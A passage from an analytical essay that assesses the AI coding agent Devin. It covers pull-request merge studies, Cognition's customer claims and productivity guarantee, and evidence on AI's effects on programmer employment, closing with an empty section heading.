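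*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) extended the data to 20 November 2025 but covered only Python projects. Maintainers merged 512 of Devin's 1,355 closed requests, or 37.8%. (The table's caption labels these as rejected requests, but the other results make sense only if they were merged.) The researchers found no consistent trend for Devin over time, so the improvement that Pinna and colleagues saw may not have continued, or may have happened mainly in other languages.

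They do give an example of Devin improving within one project, the Python library instructor. In an early request, Devin changed a file it should have left alone. The maintainer wrote "Don't edit this file at all", then complained again because Devin hadn't fully undone its changes. The same maintainer approved a later request from Devin with very little discussion. Devin may have improved by then, or the task may have been easier.

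### What seven times the odds means

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that the odds of a merge were 7.1 times as high for Claude Code as for Devin. This does not mean that maintainers were seven times as likely to merge Claude's code. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The study estimates that Claude's requests had an 84.3% chance of a merge, which gives odds of 0.843 / 0.157, or about 5.4. Devin's had a 43.0% chance, which gives odds of 0.430 / 0.570, or about 0.75. Claude's odds were therefore roughly 7.1 times Devin's, although its chance of a merge was about twice as high.

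| Agent | Estimated chance of a merge | Odds | Odds relative to Devin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84.3% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Codex | 73.5% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Cursor | 63.9% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Copilot | 59.6% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Devin | 43.0% | 0.75 | 1 |

These percentages differ from the raw rates, which were 75.8% for Claude and 37.8% for Devin. The researchers used a statistical model that allows for the fact that some projects accept more requests than others:

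logit(p) = β₀ + agent + period + project

Each agent, stage of use and project raises or lowers the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. If a project rejects nearly everything, the model attributes much of an agent's failure there to the project. This works best when several agents submit code to the same projects. If Claude and Devin mostly worked on different ones, the model can't fully separate the agent's effect from the project's.

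The estimate for Claude is also imprecise, since the data include only 219 of its requests. The study's standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3.7 to 13.7 for the odds ratio. If Devin's chance was 43%, that puts Claude's between 73% and 91%. Claude was clearly ahead in these projects, but its lead could have been much smaller or larger than estimated. Copilot's lead over Devin was not statistically significant.

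In the same study, people's pull requests had merge rates of 84% to 86%. Claude's rate was about the same, and Devin's was much lower.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of quality

Devin's acceptance rate is low partly because more of its failures are public. A developer who uses a local agent can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Codex also let users look at a change before opening a pull request. Devin opens the request itself, so a bad attempt is more likely to become a public rejection. Suppose two agents each produce 50 good changes and 50 bad ones. If the users of one discard 40 of the bad changes privately, its acceptance rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%, while the other agent's rate is 50%.

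Who uses each agent, and for what, can also affect the results. Experienced programmers may prefer one agent and beginners another, and people may give Devin jobs they don't want to supervise. None of the researchers assigned tasks to agents at random, so they couldn't rule this out. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues note that people used Devin mostly in less popular projects, which may have had different standards or less time to review requests.

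Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Devin's requests by its GitHub account name, so they may have missed some of its work. Requests that Devin opened under a user's name would count as human work. Careful users may be more likely to choose that setting, but the missing requests could bias the results in either direction.

A rejection often has little to do with the code. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Peralta and colleagues examined 717 pull requests from AI agents by hand and found that only 35.7% of the rejections happened because the agent had failed to complete the task. Maintainers can also reject a request because they no longer want the change or have already merged a different solution. Company engineers usually ask Devin for something their own team needs, so a larger share of its work there may be useful.

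Acceptance rates can also make an agent's work look better than it is. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6% of the requests they studied had received no review comments, and for Codex the figure was 98.2%. Project owners probably merged some of these without looking at them closely. Codex had the highest acceptance rate but the worst messages explaining its changes. By the researchers' measure, only 32% of its messages described both what it had changed and why, compared with 57% of Devin's.

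Devin's merged requests tended to get more comments than people's. If you picked one of each at random from the same projects, Devin's would have more comments about 68% of the time, leaving ties aside. Devin's also tended to have more commits and changed lines. This could mean that reviewers had to correct Devin more often, or that it took on larger jobs. Either way, a merge rate doesn't include the time reviewers spent.

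Bugs found after a merge are better evidence of quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests by agents with 2,275 by people. They looked for later bug fixes and traced the repaired lines back to the changes that had introduced them. Agents caused bugs about as often as people, or slightly less often. But the tracing method is unreliable. In an earlier check of the same tool, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug. The researchers also combined all five agents, and Codex had by far the most requests, so the result is weak evidence about Devin.

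Popescu and colleagues studied about 110,000 pull requests, including Devin's, and reached a less favourable result, according to the same summary of earlier work. They found that programmers later rewrote or removed code written by agents more often than code written by people.

The age of the data is the most important limitation for judging the May 2026 deal. Even the study published in July 2026 uses data from before the much better models of late 2025. The studies are good evidence that Devin was behind its main rivals in public projects during 2025, particularly at fixing bugs, but they don't show whether it was still behind when Cognition reached a $26 billion valuation. Repeating the same counts with 2026 data would answer that question with fairly little work.

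### Output inside companies

Companies want more finished software, which a higher merge rate does not guarantee. Two 2026 studies measured output more directly, though neither tested Devin specifically.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that the company later undid did not rise.

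That is an impressive result, but it is harder to interpret because developers ordered to produce twice as many pull requests can split one large change into two small ones. The steady revert rate counts against careless work, because serious failures would have forced the company to undo more of it. It is weaker evidence about code that works but is awkward to change, since teams rarely revert code for that reason. The same revert rate on twice as many requests also means twice as many reverted changes.

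Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If the same team saw both the 180% and 30% increases, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

This could mean that AI produces a lot of code of little value, but a bottleneck elsewhere in the release process could produce the same figures even if all of the code is useful. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, of which writing code takes 3.6 and design, review and testing take 6.4. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, that part takes 1.3 weeks. The release then takes 7.7 weeks, and the team can make 30% more releases a year. Even if writing code took no time, the team could make only 56% more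 releases than it did without AI.

If reviewing and testing are the bottleneck, Cognition would benefit if Devin could take over that work too, as the company is trying to make it do. A customer who expects releases to grow as fast as pull requests would be disappointed. The flat downloads are harder to explain by a bottleneck. They suggest that many of the additional releases added little that users wanted, or that demand had never depended much on how often new versions came out.

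Gains can also fade. Pinna and colleagues cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up mainly during the first two months and then returned to its earlier pace. Meanwhile, the code became more complex and automatic checks produced more warnings. The study covers an older local agent, but it is a reason to be careful with results from a short pilot.

### Randomised trials

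A randomised trial could separate the effect of an agent from the choices of the people who use it. No published trial appears to cover Devin.

Trials of other tools have given very different results. Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested the next lines of code. In 2025, METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI when working on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks, and most used Cursor with Claude models. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them faster. Self-reported time savings, including those from Devin's users, are therefore weak evidence.

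METR's later experiment is the closest recent evidence. METR reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less time, and that range also included no effect. Many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment often missed the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR therefore thought the true gains were probably larger.

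That problem will make Devin hard to test, because engineers who are used to handing over their least favourite jobs may refuse to take them back. Timing one task at a time would also miss any gain from running several agents at once. A better trial would assign Devin to some teams and a local agent to others for a few months, then compare how much work each team shipped, how many hours it spent on review and how much of the code it had to rewrite.

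## What customers report

No Devin customer appears to have published a trial of that kind. Most of the public evidence from companies is success stories told by Cognition. When it announced the $26 billion valuation in May 2026, Cognition wrote that Mercedes-Benz had cut a software project from eight months to eight days, and that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of security vulnerabilities automatically. In December, Cognition also reported large savings at Citi and recovered sales at the clothing retailer Gap.

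### Mercedes-Benz: eight months or eight days

The Mercedes project was a "legacy modernization", which usually means rewriting old software in a newer language or moving it to newer systems. The May announcement gives the result in one sentence, without quoting anyone at Mercedes-Benz or stating the size of the program or how many people worked on it.

Eight months is about 243 days, so the project went about 30 times as fast in calendar time. Companies rarely do the same project twice, so the eight months was probably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Devin. Estimates for old software can be far too high or too low, because nobody fully knows what the code contains until someone starts changing it.

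The reduction in labour could be much larger or smaller than 30-fold. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mercedes had planned to put four engineers on the project for 170 working days. That would be 680 days of labour if they worked on nothing else, but only 170 if they spent three-quarters of their time on other projects while they waited for approvals, test systems or answers from other teams. During the eight days with Devin, engineers still had to give instructions and review and correct the code. The table shows the reduction in labour in each case.

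| Labour without Devin | Two engineers review for eight days | Ten engineers review for eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 680 days (no waiting) | 43 times less | 8.5 times less |
| 170 days (three-quarters waiting) | 11 times less | 2.1 times less |

All four cases fit Cognition's sentence, but the bottom row is a reason to doubt the eight days. Devin can write code faster, but that doesn't make another department approve a change sooner. If most of the original schedule was spent waiting for approvals, either Mercedes also shortened the approvals or the eight days cover only the coding.

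A Japanese case avoids this problem because it measures labour. Sapporo's city government modernised over a million lines of old code in 50 engineering months instead of an estimated 200, according to Forkast, the news site whose writers appear to be AI systems. The 200 months is again an estimate and the source is weak, but the fourfold gain in labour is more useful to a company planning its budget than the 30-fold gain in calendar time.

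### Itaú: 70% of what?

Cognition's descriptions of the Itaú result don't all mean the same thing. The May announcement refers to security vulnerabilities in general. Under the heading "Itaú on Devin Security", Cognition describes a narrower process. The scanning programs SonarQube, Fortify and Veracode search the bank's code for dangerous patterns, and when one flags an issue, Devin writes a fix and engineers review it. Cognition says about 70% of vulnerabilities are now "resolved automatically". In a post on X, reproduced by the aggregator traeai, Cognition instead credits Devin with resolving 70% of Itaú's backlog of issues from these scanners.

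A bank can clear most of its backlog of old problems once while new ones keep arriving, so fixing 70% of new issues as they appear would be a more lasting achievement. In both cases, the 70% applies only to problems that the scanners found. Scanners are good at spotting known patterns, such as a password stored in the code, but much worse at detecting that a customer can approve her own loan.

Engineers still check each patch that Devin writes "automatically", so the bank saves the time it takes to investigate and write a fix, minus the time to review it. Cognition's descriptions don't give the share of issues that Itaú fixed before it had Devin, or how long a fix took. If the bank already fixed 60%, the improvement is small. The remaining 30% could also include the most dangerous flaws, because routine ones, such as an outdated library, are the easiest to hand to an agent.

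Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale* reports that the bank, which has over 17,000 people working in technology, also moved 59 services from Microsoft's .NET platform to Java six times as fast and migrated 800 database objects five times as fast. Repetitive conversions like these have suited Devin from the start. Cognition also says the bank doubled its test coverage, the share of code that automatic tests run, though the rise from about 50% to over 90% is closer to 1.8 times. The increase would be an improvement if the new tests can catch faults, but a test can run a line of code without checking the result.

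### Citi: a 30% fall in vendor spending

The claim about Citi matters most because it involves a large sum and the bank's chief executive has discussed it publicly. Cognition wrote in December that Citi had deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers, "driving 30% savings" in spending on technology vendors, for a return of more than 20 times. Cognition cites the transcript of Citi's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026.

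According to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026), Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on that call that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% from a year earlier and that the initiative was helping the bank keep more work in-house. By this account, she gave Devin only some of the credit, while Cognition's wording gives it all the credit.

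Citi began using Devin in July 2025, at the start of the quarter used for comparison, so the timing fits a large effect from Devin. But Citi was making many other changes that year. Butcher (2026), in *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought*, reports three rounds of job cuts in New York covering 820 people, plus further cuts elsewhere, mostly in middle- and back-office teams. A bank cutting costs that widely would probably have cancelled or renegotiated some vendor contracts even without a coding agent. Staff were also using other AI tools. Citi says more than 80% of the 180,000 employees with access to these tools use them regularly.

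A fall in vendor spending is also larger than the saving if the bank's own staff take over the work. Suppose a bank (again with invented figures) cuts its vendor bill from $100 million to $70 million and pays $1.5 million for Devin. The $30 million cut is 20 times what the bank paid for Devin. If the bank's own engineers spent $10 million worth of time on work that vendors used to do, the saving is $20 million and the return is about 13 times. If half of that saving would have happened anyway, the return attributable to Devin is just under 7 times, which would still be excellent but is a third of the advertised figure.

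Wu has projected that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes. If that is 30% of the earlier vendor bill, the bill was $5 billion. EconoTimes compares the projection with the roughly $2 billion a year that Citi spends on technology advances, but 30% of that would be $600 million. So Wu was either using a much broader measure of spending or expecting much deeper cuts. At a return above 20 times, a $1.5 billion saving would mean that Citi pays Cognition less than $75 million a year, or about $5,400 per engineer, which is plausible.

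Wu also said that customers usually calculate a return on Devin of 6 to 15 times what they spend, with an average of about 12. Nobody has audited those calculations. If they are right, the Citi return that Cognition cited in its funding announcement is exceptional, because it is well above the top of that range.

The most believable Citi figure is more modest. EconoTimes reports that the bank completed launches of products built with Devin 30% to 40% faster than earlier efforts, though the article doesn't make clear who supplied the number. A launch includes design, approval and testing, so the figure measures something the bank's customers would notice. It is also close to the 30% rise in software releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found across AI tools.

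### Gap: sales saved from downtime

According to Cognition, Gap began using Devin less than three months before the December announcement and has since recovered millions in sales otherwise lost to downtime. Cognition links this claim to Kell's *After a week of outages that put IT resiliency to the test* (2026), a Fortune article featuring Gap's chief technology officer, Sven Gerjets. The article appeared on 25 November, so the sales presumably predate the Black Friday weekend. The next day, Gap Inc. confirmed in a press release that its technology teams use Devin to quickly resolve problems that can disrupt online shopping.

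Recovered sales are hard to calculate because they depend on what would have happened if an outage had lasted longer. Suppose Gap's websites sell $600,000 of clothes an hour, and Devin helps engineers find a fault in one hour instead of four. The sites take $1.8 million in the three hours saved. But many shoppers who find a site down come back that evening. If two-thirds of them would have done so, Gap saved $600,000 in sales and much less in profit. The four hours is also a guess, because nobody knows how quickly the engineers would have found the fault by themselves.

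"Millions" could therefore come from two or three incidents. Helping to find faults quickly could still be one of Devin's more valuable uses, because it can read logs and code as soon as an alert arrives, and an engineer can check its diagnosis before changing anything. Gap could make a much stronger case by publishing how long its outages lasted before and after September, over a full year.

### How far success stories can be trusted

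These cases are good evidence that Devin can do certain kinds of work inside large, cautious organisations. A bank with 14,000 engineers on Devin kept expanding its use for more than a year, which suggests that coding agents are useful beyond startups. Of the eight large organisations that Cognition listed as customers in May, five (Citi, Mercedes-Benz, Goldman Sachs, Elevance and the US Navy) were on its list again in December. Dell, Santander and the US Army were not on the later list, but they may still be customers, since Cognition was naming examples.

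The fact that customers keep paying is better evidence than any single percentage, because they can see their own failures and Cognition's readers can't. But it shows what customers believe more than what they have measured. Wu himself wrote in *AI should earn its keep* (2026) that most companies spending heavily on AI can't tell what they are getting for it.

Cognition chose these cases, so they can't show what a typical customer gains. It could truthfully announce one exceptional project even if most customers gained far less. The largest claims also tend to cover the smallest pieces of work. In the December announcement, an engineer at the AI company Mercor called 10 to 15 times "a lower bound" on their own productivity gain. Sapporo reported a fourfold gain on a large conversion, and entire product launches at Citi sped up by 30% to 40%.

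These customers probably also had a lot of help. Wu describes Cognition's staff joining large customers' teams to pick high-value projects, work through the backlog alongside engineers and run workshops. A company that only buys licences may do worse. McKinsey, which sells that sort of help, made a similar point about moving from a pilot to a whole company: "It's a completely different thing to scale it across 2,000 developers" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*).

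### The productivity guarantee

In June 2026, Cognition introduced a measure that covers ordinary work as well as the best projects. An AI agent reviews each of a customer's completed Devin sessions and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for the same result. Cognition attached a guarantee to these estimates. If a large customer gets less engineering value from Devin than it pays for, Cognition makes up the difference in free usage, up to $10 million.

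Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) explains the method, which first discards sessions that produced nothing useful. A session that opened pull requests counts only if someone merged at least one of them. For sessions without a pull request, such as bug investigations, an AI classifier judges whether Devin made meaningful progress and removes 1% to 20% of them, depending on the customer.

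The agent then works out how a competent engineer would have done the job, ignoring Devin's detours and failed attempts. If the user supplied a detailed plan, it counts only the time to carry out the plan. It assumes the engineer already has the necessary skills, even if the real user would have had to learn a new programming language first. These choices are cautious, and they make the measure a good deal better than counting lines or commits. In a subset of the test sessions, the number of changed lines explained 27% of the variation in engineers' own estimates of the time (on a logarithmic scale), while the agent's estimates explained 54% across the full test set.

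To check the agent's estimates, Cognition asked 126 users at its business customers how long 258 sessions would have taken them without Devin. It used 25 sessions to develop the system and the other 233 to test it. The correlation between the agent's estimates and the users' was 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, which treats an error of a factor of two the same for short and long tasks. About half the estimates were within a factor of two of the user's answer. A similar system built by METR reached 0.83, but on only 34 sessions from seven of its own staff.

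At first, the agent's estimates were consistently lower than the users'. Cognition corrected this with a formula:

h = 2.28 × m^0.923

Here m is the agent's first estimate in hours and h is the corrected one. The correction raises a 3-hour estimate to 6.3 hours. Multiplying every estimate by 2.08 works almost as well, so the correction roughly doubles the value Devin appears to deliver.

Whether that is fair depends on how accurate the users' estimates are. Users may well know better than an AI how long work takes in their own code. But they were guessing about work they hadn't done, and those interviewed on video knew they were talking to Cognition. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Cognition acknowledges that self-reports may be biased, and it left some margin for this. The users' estimates still add up to 1.4 times the agent's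 corrected total, so the margin would disappear if users overstated the time by 40%.

Cognition argues that errors in individual estimates cancel out over many sessions. At a company with thousands of users, this is mostly true of errors that differ from person to person, but adding more sessions won't remove an error that most users share.

The estimates also leave out some costs. Cognition doesn't mention deducting the time engineers spend reviewing Devin's work, and it acknowledges that bugs found after a merge don't reduce the total. An hour of work also isn't necessarily worth an hour's pay. If Devin writes a tool in one session that would have taken an engineer a week, the company saves nothing unless someone needed the tool.

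### What the guarantee pays

Near the end of a customer's annual contract, Cognition converts the hours into dollars at what Wu calls a "standard global rate" and compares the result with what the customer used. He doesn't give the rate. Suppose a customer has used $6 million worth of Devin and the agent credits it with 90,000 hours. With invented hourly rates, the payment depends heavily on how Cognition does the conversion:

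| Calculation | Value | Credit owed |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 hours at $75 | $6.75 million | none |
| 90,000 hours at $60 | $5.4 million | $600,000 |
| 90,000 hours at $75, minus 20,000 hours of review | $5.25 million | $750,000 |
| 90,000 hours at $75, without the doubling | about $3.2 million | about $2.8 million |

Cognition designed the estimator, chose the rate and decides who qualifies. According to Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*, customers must use Devin "at meaningful scale" and meet technical and engagement requirements. Customers who use Devin little or carelessly are the most likely to get poor value, but these requirements may exclude them from the guarantee.

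The threshold is also low. Cognition pays only if a customer's return is below 1, while Wu puts the average at about 12. If he is right, the guarantee will cost the company almost nothing. A customer with a return of 2 would get no credit, even if it had expected far more. The credit is for more Devin, which costs Cognition less than the list price to provide and is worth little to a company that couldn't make good use of the first $6 million.

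Still, few software companies offer to pay anything when their product disappoints, and Cognition published enough of its method for others to find its weaknesses. Wu also wrote that the measure "does not replace measuring ROI" (return on investment).

A customer could check the estimates fairly cheaply by picking 100 sessions at random, each from a different user, and asking engineers who haven't seen the agent's answers how long the work should take. If the errors are about as large as in Cognition's test, this sample would reveal a general overstatement of more than about 20%. Timing engineers as they do some of the tasks by hand would be slower and more expensive, but it would give measured hours instead of estimates.

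## Whether Devin replaces programmers

Cognition measures Devin's value in the hours of work it saves engineers, and a customer could treat those savings as a reason to employ fewer engineers. When TechCrunch asked Wu in an interview whether Devin could replace a mid-level programmer, he answered "yes, and no", and added that replacing humans "has never been our view". Hong, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, dates the interview to 29 May 2026.

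His reasons were partly personal. He and his colleagues are programmers, and they thought of Devin as a "buddy who helps you build more". He expects agents to take over maintenance that programmers dislike and leave them more time to create things. He had said much the same the year before the funding round. In Every's *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code*, an interview recorded after the Windsurf purchase, he said the team would be "way less excited" about its work if it expected the end of programming.

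Cognition's marketing suggests that Devin does replace programmers. The company launched Devin as the "first AI software engineer", which is a job title, and repeated the phrase in its May announcement. The same post promised "self-driving software development", which implies, by analogy with self-driving cars, that software won't need a programmer. But the post ended by inviting people to apply for jobs in "a world with many more software engineers".

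### Tasks, jobs and employment

If a team of ten engineers spends 40% of its time on maintenance and Devin takes over all of it, Devin replaces four engineers' worth of tasks. The employer might then cut four jobs, leave posts empty when people quit, or keep everyone and build features it had put off. Even if it cuts jobs, the total number of programmers might not fall, because those engineers might find work at companies that can now afford custom software.

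Wu accepts that Devin replaces tasks. He told Every that tedious work usually goes to the most junior people on a team, "but now that's Devin". Devin makes 89% of Cognition's own commits, so there is little reason to doubt him. The dispute is over whether Devin also replaces jobs and how it affects total employment.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that AI strongly substituted for people in particular tasks but had only a modest effect on overall employment. Companies that adopted it became more productive and needed more workers, which offset the lower demand for people in the most exposed occupations. Programmers could still lose out, because theirs is one of the most exposed occupations and the new jobs may go to other people.

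### When cheaper software needs more engineers

Wu's optimism depends on demand for software. Asked in Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents* when he would hire his last human engineer, Wu predicted that engineers would mostly stop looking at code within two to four years, but that there would be "way more software engineers, not fewer". He cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Wu thinks software is the best modern example because people never seem to run out of demand for it.

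However, people can buy more software while companies employ fewer engineers to make it. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI doubles each engineer's output and the price of software halves. If e is the elasticity, purchases rise by a factor of 2^e. Each engineer now produces twice as much, so:

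engineers needed afterwards / engineers needed before = 2^e / 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Software bought | Engineers needed | Engineers needed if the price falls by only a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as many | 0.58 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same number | 0.67 times as many |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as many | 0.77 times as many |

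In every row people buy more software, but engineers gain jobs only if the elasticity is above 1. Wu's observation that demand never runs out doesn't show that the elasticity is that high.

The third column also assumes that engineers' pay is the only cost and that customers get the whole saving. But software companies have to pay for the agents and may keep some of the saving as profit. If the price falls by only a quarter, as in the last column, the number of engineers rises only if the elasticity is above 2.4. The more Cognition and its suppliers charge for agents, the weaker Wu's argument becomes.

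A doubling of output may also be too much to assume. If finished software per engineer rises by 30%, close to the increase in releases found across AI tools, and the price falls in proportion, the effect on jobs would be small. The number of engineers needed would fall by about 12% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 14% at an elasticity of 1.5.

Crane and Soto, two Federal Reserve economists, make the same argument about demand in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026). They don't claim to know what will happen, but they think employment is more likely to rise in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Bank tellers are a mildly encouraging precedent. Cash machines took over much of their work, but the number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly flat after 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

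Wu's prediction would also be more likely to come true if the meaning of "software engineer" changed. He told Stripe that the job will become "just telling your computer what to do". By that definition, an accountant who has an agent build a billing program might count as an engineer. The number of engineers could then grow even as people who now write code for a living lose work.

### Programmers' employment since 2022

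The number of programmers in the United States is still growing, but much more slowly than before. Crane and Soto used a monthly government survey of households to track occupations in which programming is an important skill, which cover about 5.8 million jobs. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and about 1% a year afterwards.

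Some of this slowdown has nothing to do with AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive for companies. To account for problems that affected whole industries, Crane and Soto built a benchmark in which the number of programmers in each industry grows at the same rate as its other staff. Relative to this benchmark, programmers' employment growth slowed by about 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that comes to about 500,000 jobs that would otherwise have existed.

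The researchers don't conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of the people concerned found other work, perhaps in jobs that now use their programming skills. AI as Normal Technology, a site by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, adds that the method can't capture self-employment, so some may have started their own businesses. The result also depends somewhat on how programmers are defined. When Crane and Soto made their definition about a quarter narrower or broader, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The occupations least exposed to AI showed no similar slowdown in most versions of the test, which supports the researchers' result.

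Devin can't have caused much of this. The gap between programmers' employment and the benchmark widened in mid-2024, when Devin was still available only by invitation and its yearly revenue was at most about $1 million. If AI was responsible, the cause was probably earlier coding assistants or managers' expectations of what would come next. Companies that expect to need fewer programmers can stop hiring before the tools are good enough to replace anyone.

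### The youngest programmers

Recent graduates have fared much worse than experienced engineers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Much of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of the young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

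The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The effect is hard to see from outside because a company that doesn't hire a graduate has no layoff to announce.

Software developers show the same pattern. By July 2026, employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly among the next-youngest, but had grown among older ones, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses similar payroll data. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20% and reports a 15% rise in American software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. That is good news for experienced engineers, though some listings may not lead to a hire. Listings are also probably still far below their peak since, according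 to Crane and Soto, they fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The strongest reason for doubt is education. Young workers' employment differed by 17.9 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so it was only weakly significant. The job market may have worsened for young graduates in general. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

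*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a shorter summary by the same researchers, gives reasons to suspect AI anyway. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI rather than work on them with it. This last result is awkward for Cognition because, although Wu calls Devin a buddy, customers mainly hand it a task and review the result.

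In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on overall American unemployment to be slight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau study that found similar patterns by age and industry in government records, with fewer people entering entry-level jobs. Neither study covers programmers alone, and a broad average could hide a large effect on them.

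The payroll records may exaggerate the gap, however, because national surveys show a smaller one. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. But the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the end of the pandemic's effect doesn't fully explain their later fall.

Wu expected young engineers to benefit. He told Every that they could skip the dull years and go straight to being managers or architects, as if attending an "officer's school". That may be true for those who get hired, but so far companies seem to be taking on fewer beginners. If this continues, it is unclear where they will find experienced engineers in ten years.

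### Companies that adopt coding agents

If agents replaced jobs directly, companies that adopted them early should have shrunk their engineering teams compared with companies that waited. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared early adopters with later ones and with firms that had not adopted the tools, assuming that all would have followed similar paths without them. That is plausible if each firm's start date depended largely on how long its legal and security checks took.

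After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Employment did not change significantly. The results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineering staff they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The study is therefore good evidence against mass replacement up to early 2026, but weak evidence against moderate cuts to engineering staff.

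Chen and Stratton also found that after coding agents came into use, code review took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This may protect jobs, because as long as people have to check the code, writing it faster creates extra work for some of them. Cognition is trying to remove this protection by having Devin review and test code as well.

The data covered GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code rather than Devin, and ended before most of the growth that Cognition reported in 2026. The study also couldn't detect a fall in hiring that affected adopters and other firms equally, which could happen if they all expected AI to improve.

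### Layoffs attributed to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that many companies blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In April, Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive mainly cited AI and said it generated 65% of the company's new code, but an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts. The layoffs also included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts driven by AI would more likely have fallen on programmers across the company. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining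 layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than a lack of money.

New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. The true share is probably higher, since companies gain nothing by ticking the box. Employers seem to explain layoffs differently to investors and regulators, so neither explanation is a reliable measure of AI's role.

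In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, also cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. If that is right, beliefs about future agents have led to more job losses than the agents themselves. A phrase like "first AI software engineer" could then affect hiring even if Devin can't do an engineer's whole job.

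Layoff counts also leave out the effect on people whom companies never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and they have a good case that AI had not caused mass layoffs of programmers by mid-2026. The "won't" in their title is much harder to defend. They argue that AI speeds up the execution of software work, but that deciding what to build and delivering it to users will remain hard to automate, however capable AI becomes. Agents have already started on both. Cognition wants Devin to investigate every alert before a person does. Its Bots can run a project for weeks, and all the employment data comes from before they existed.

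### Cognition's own staff

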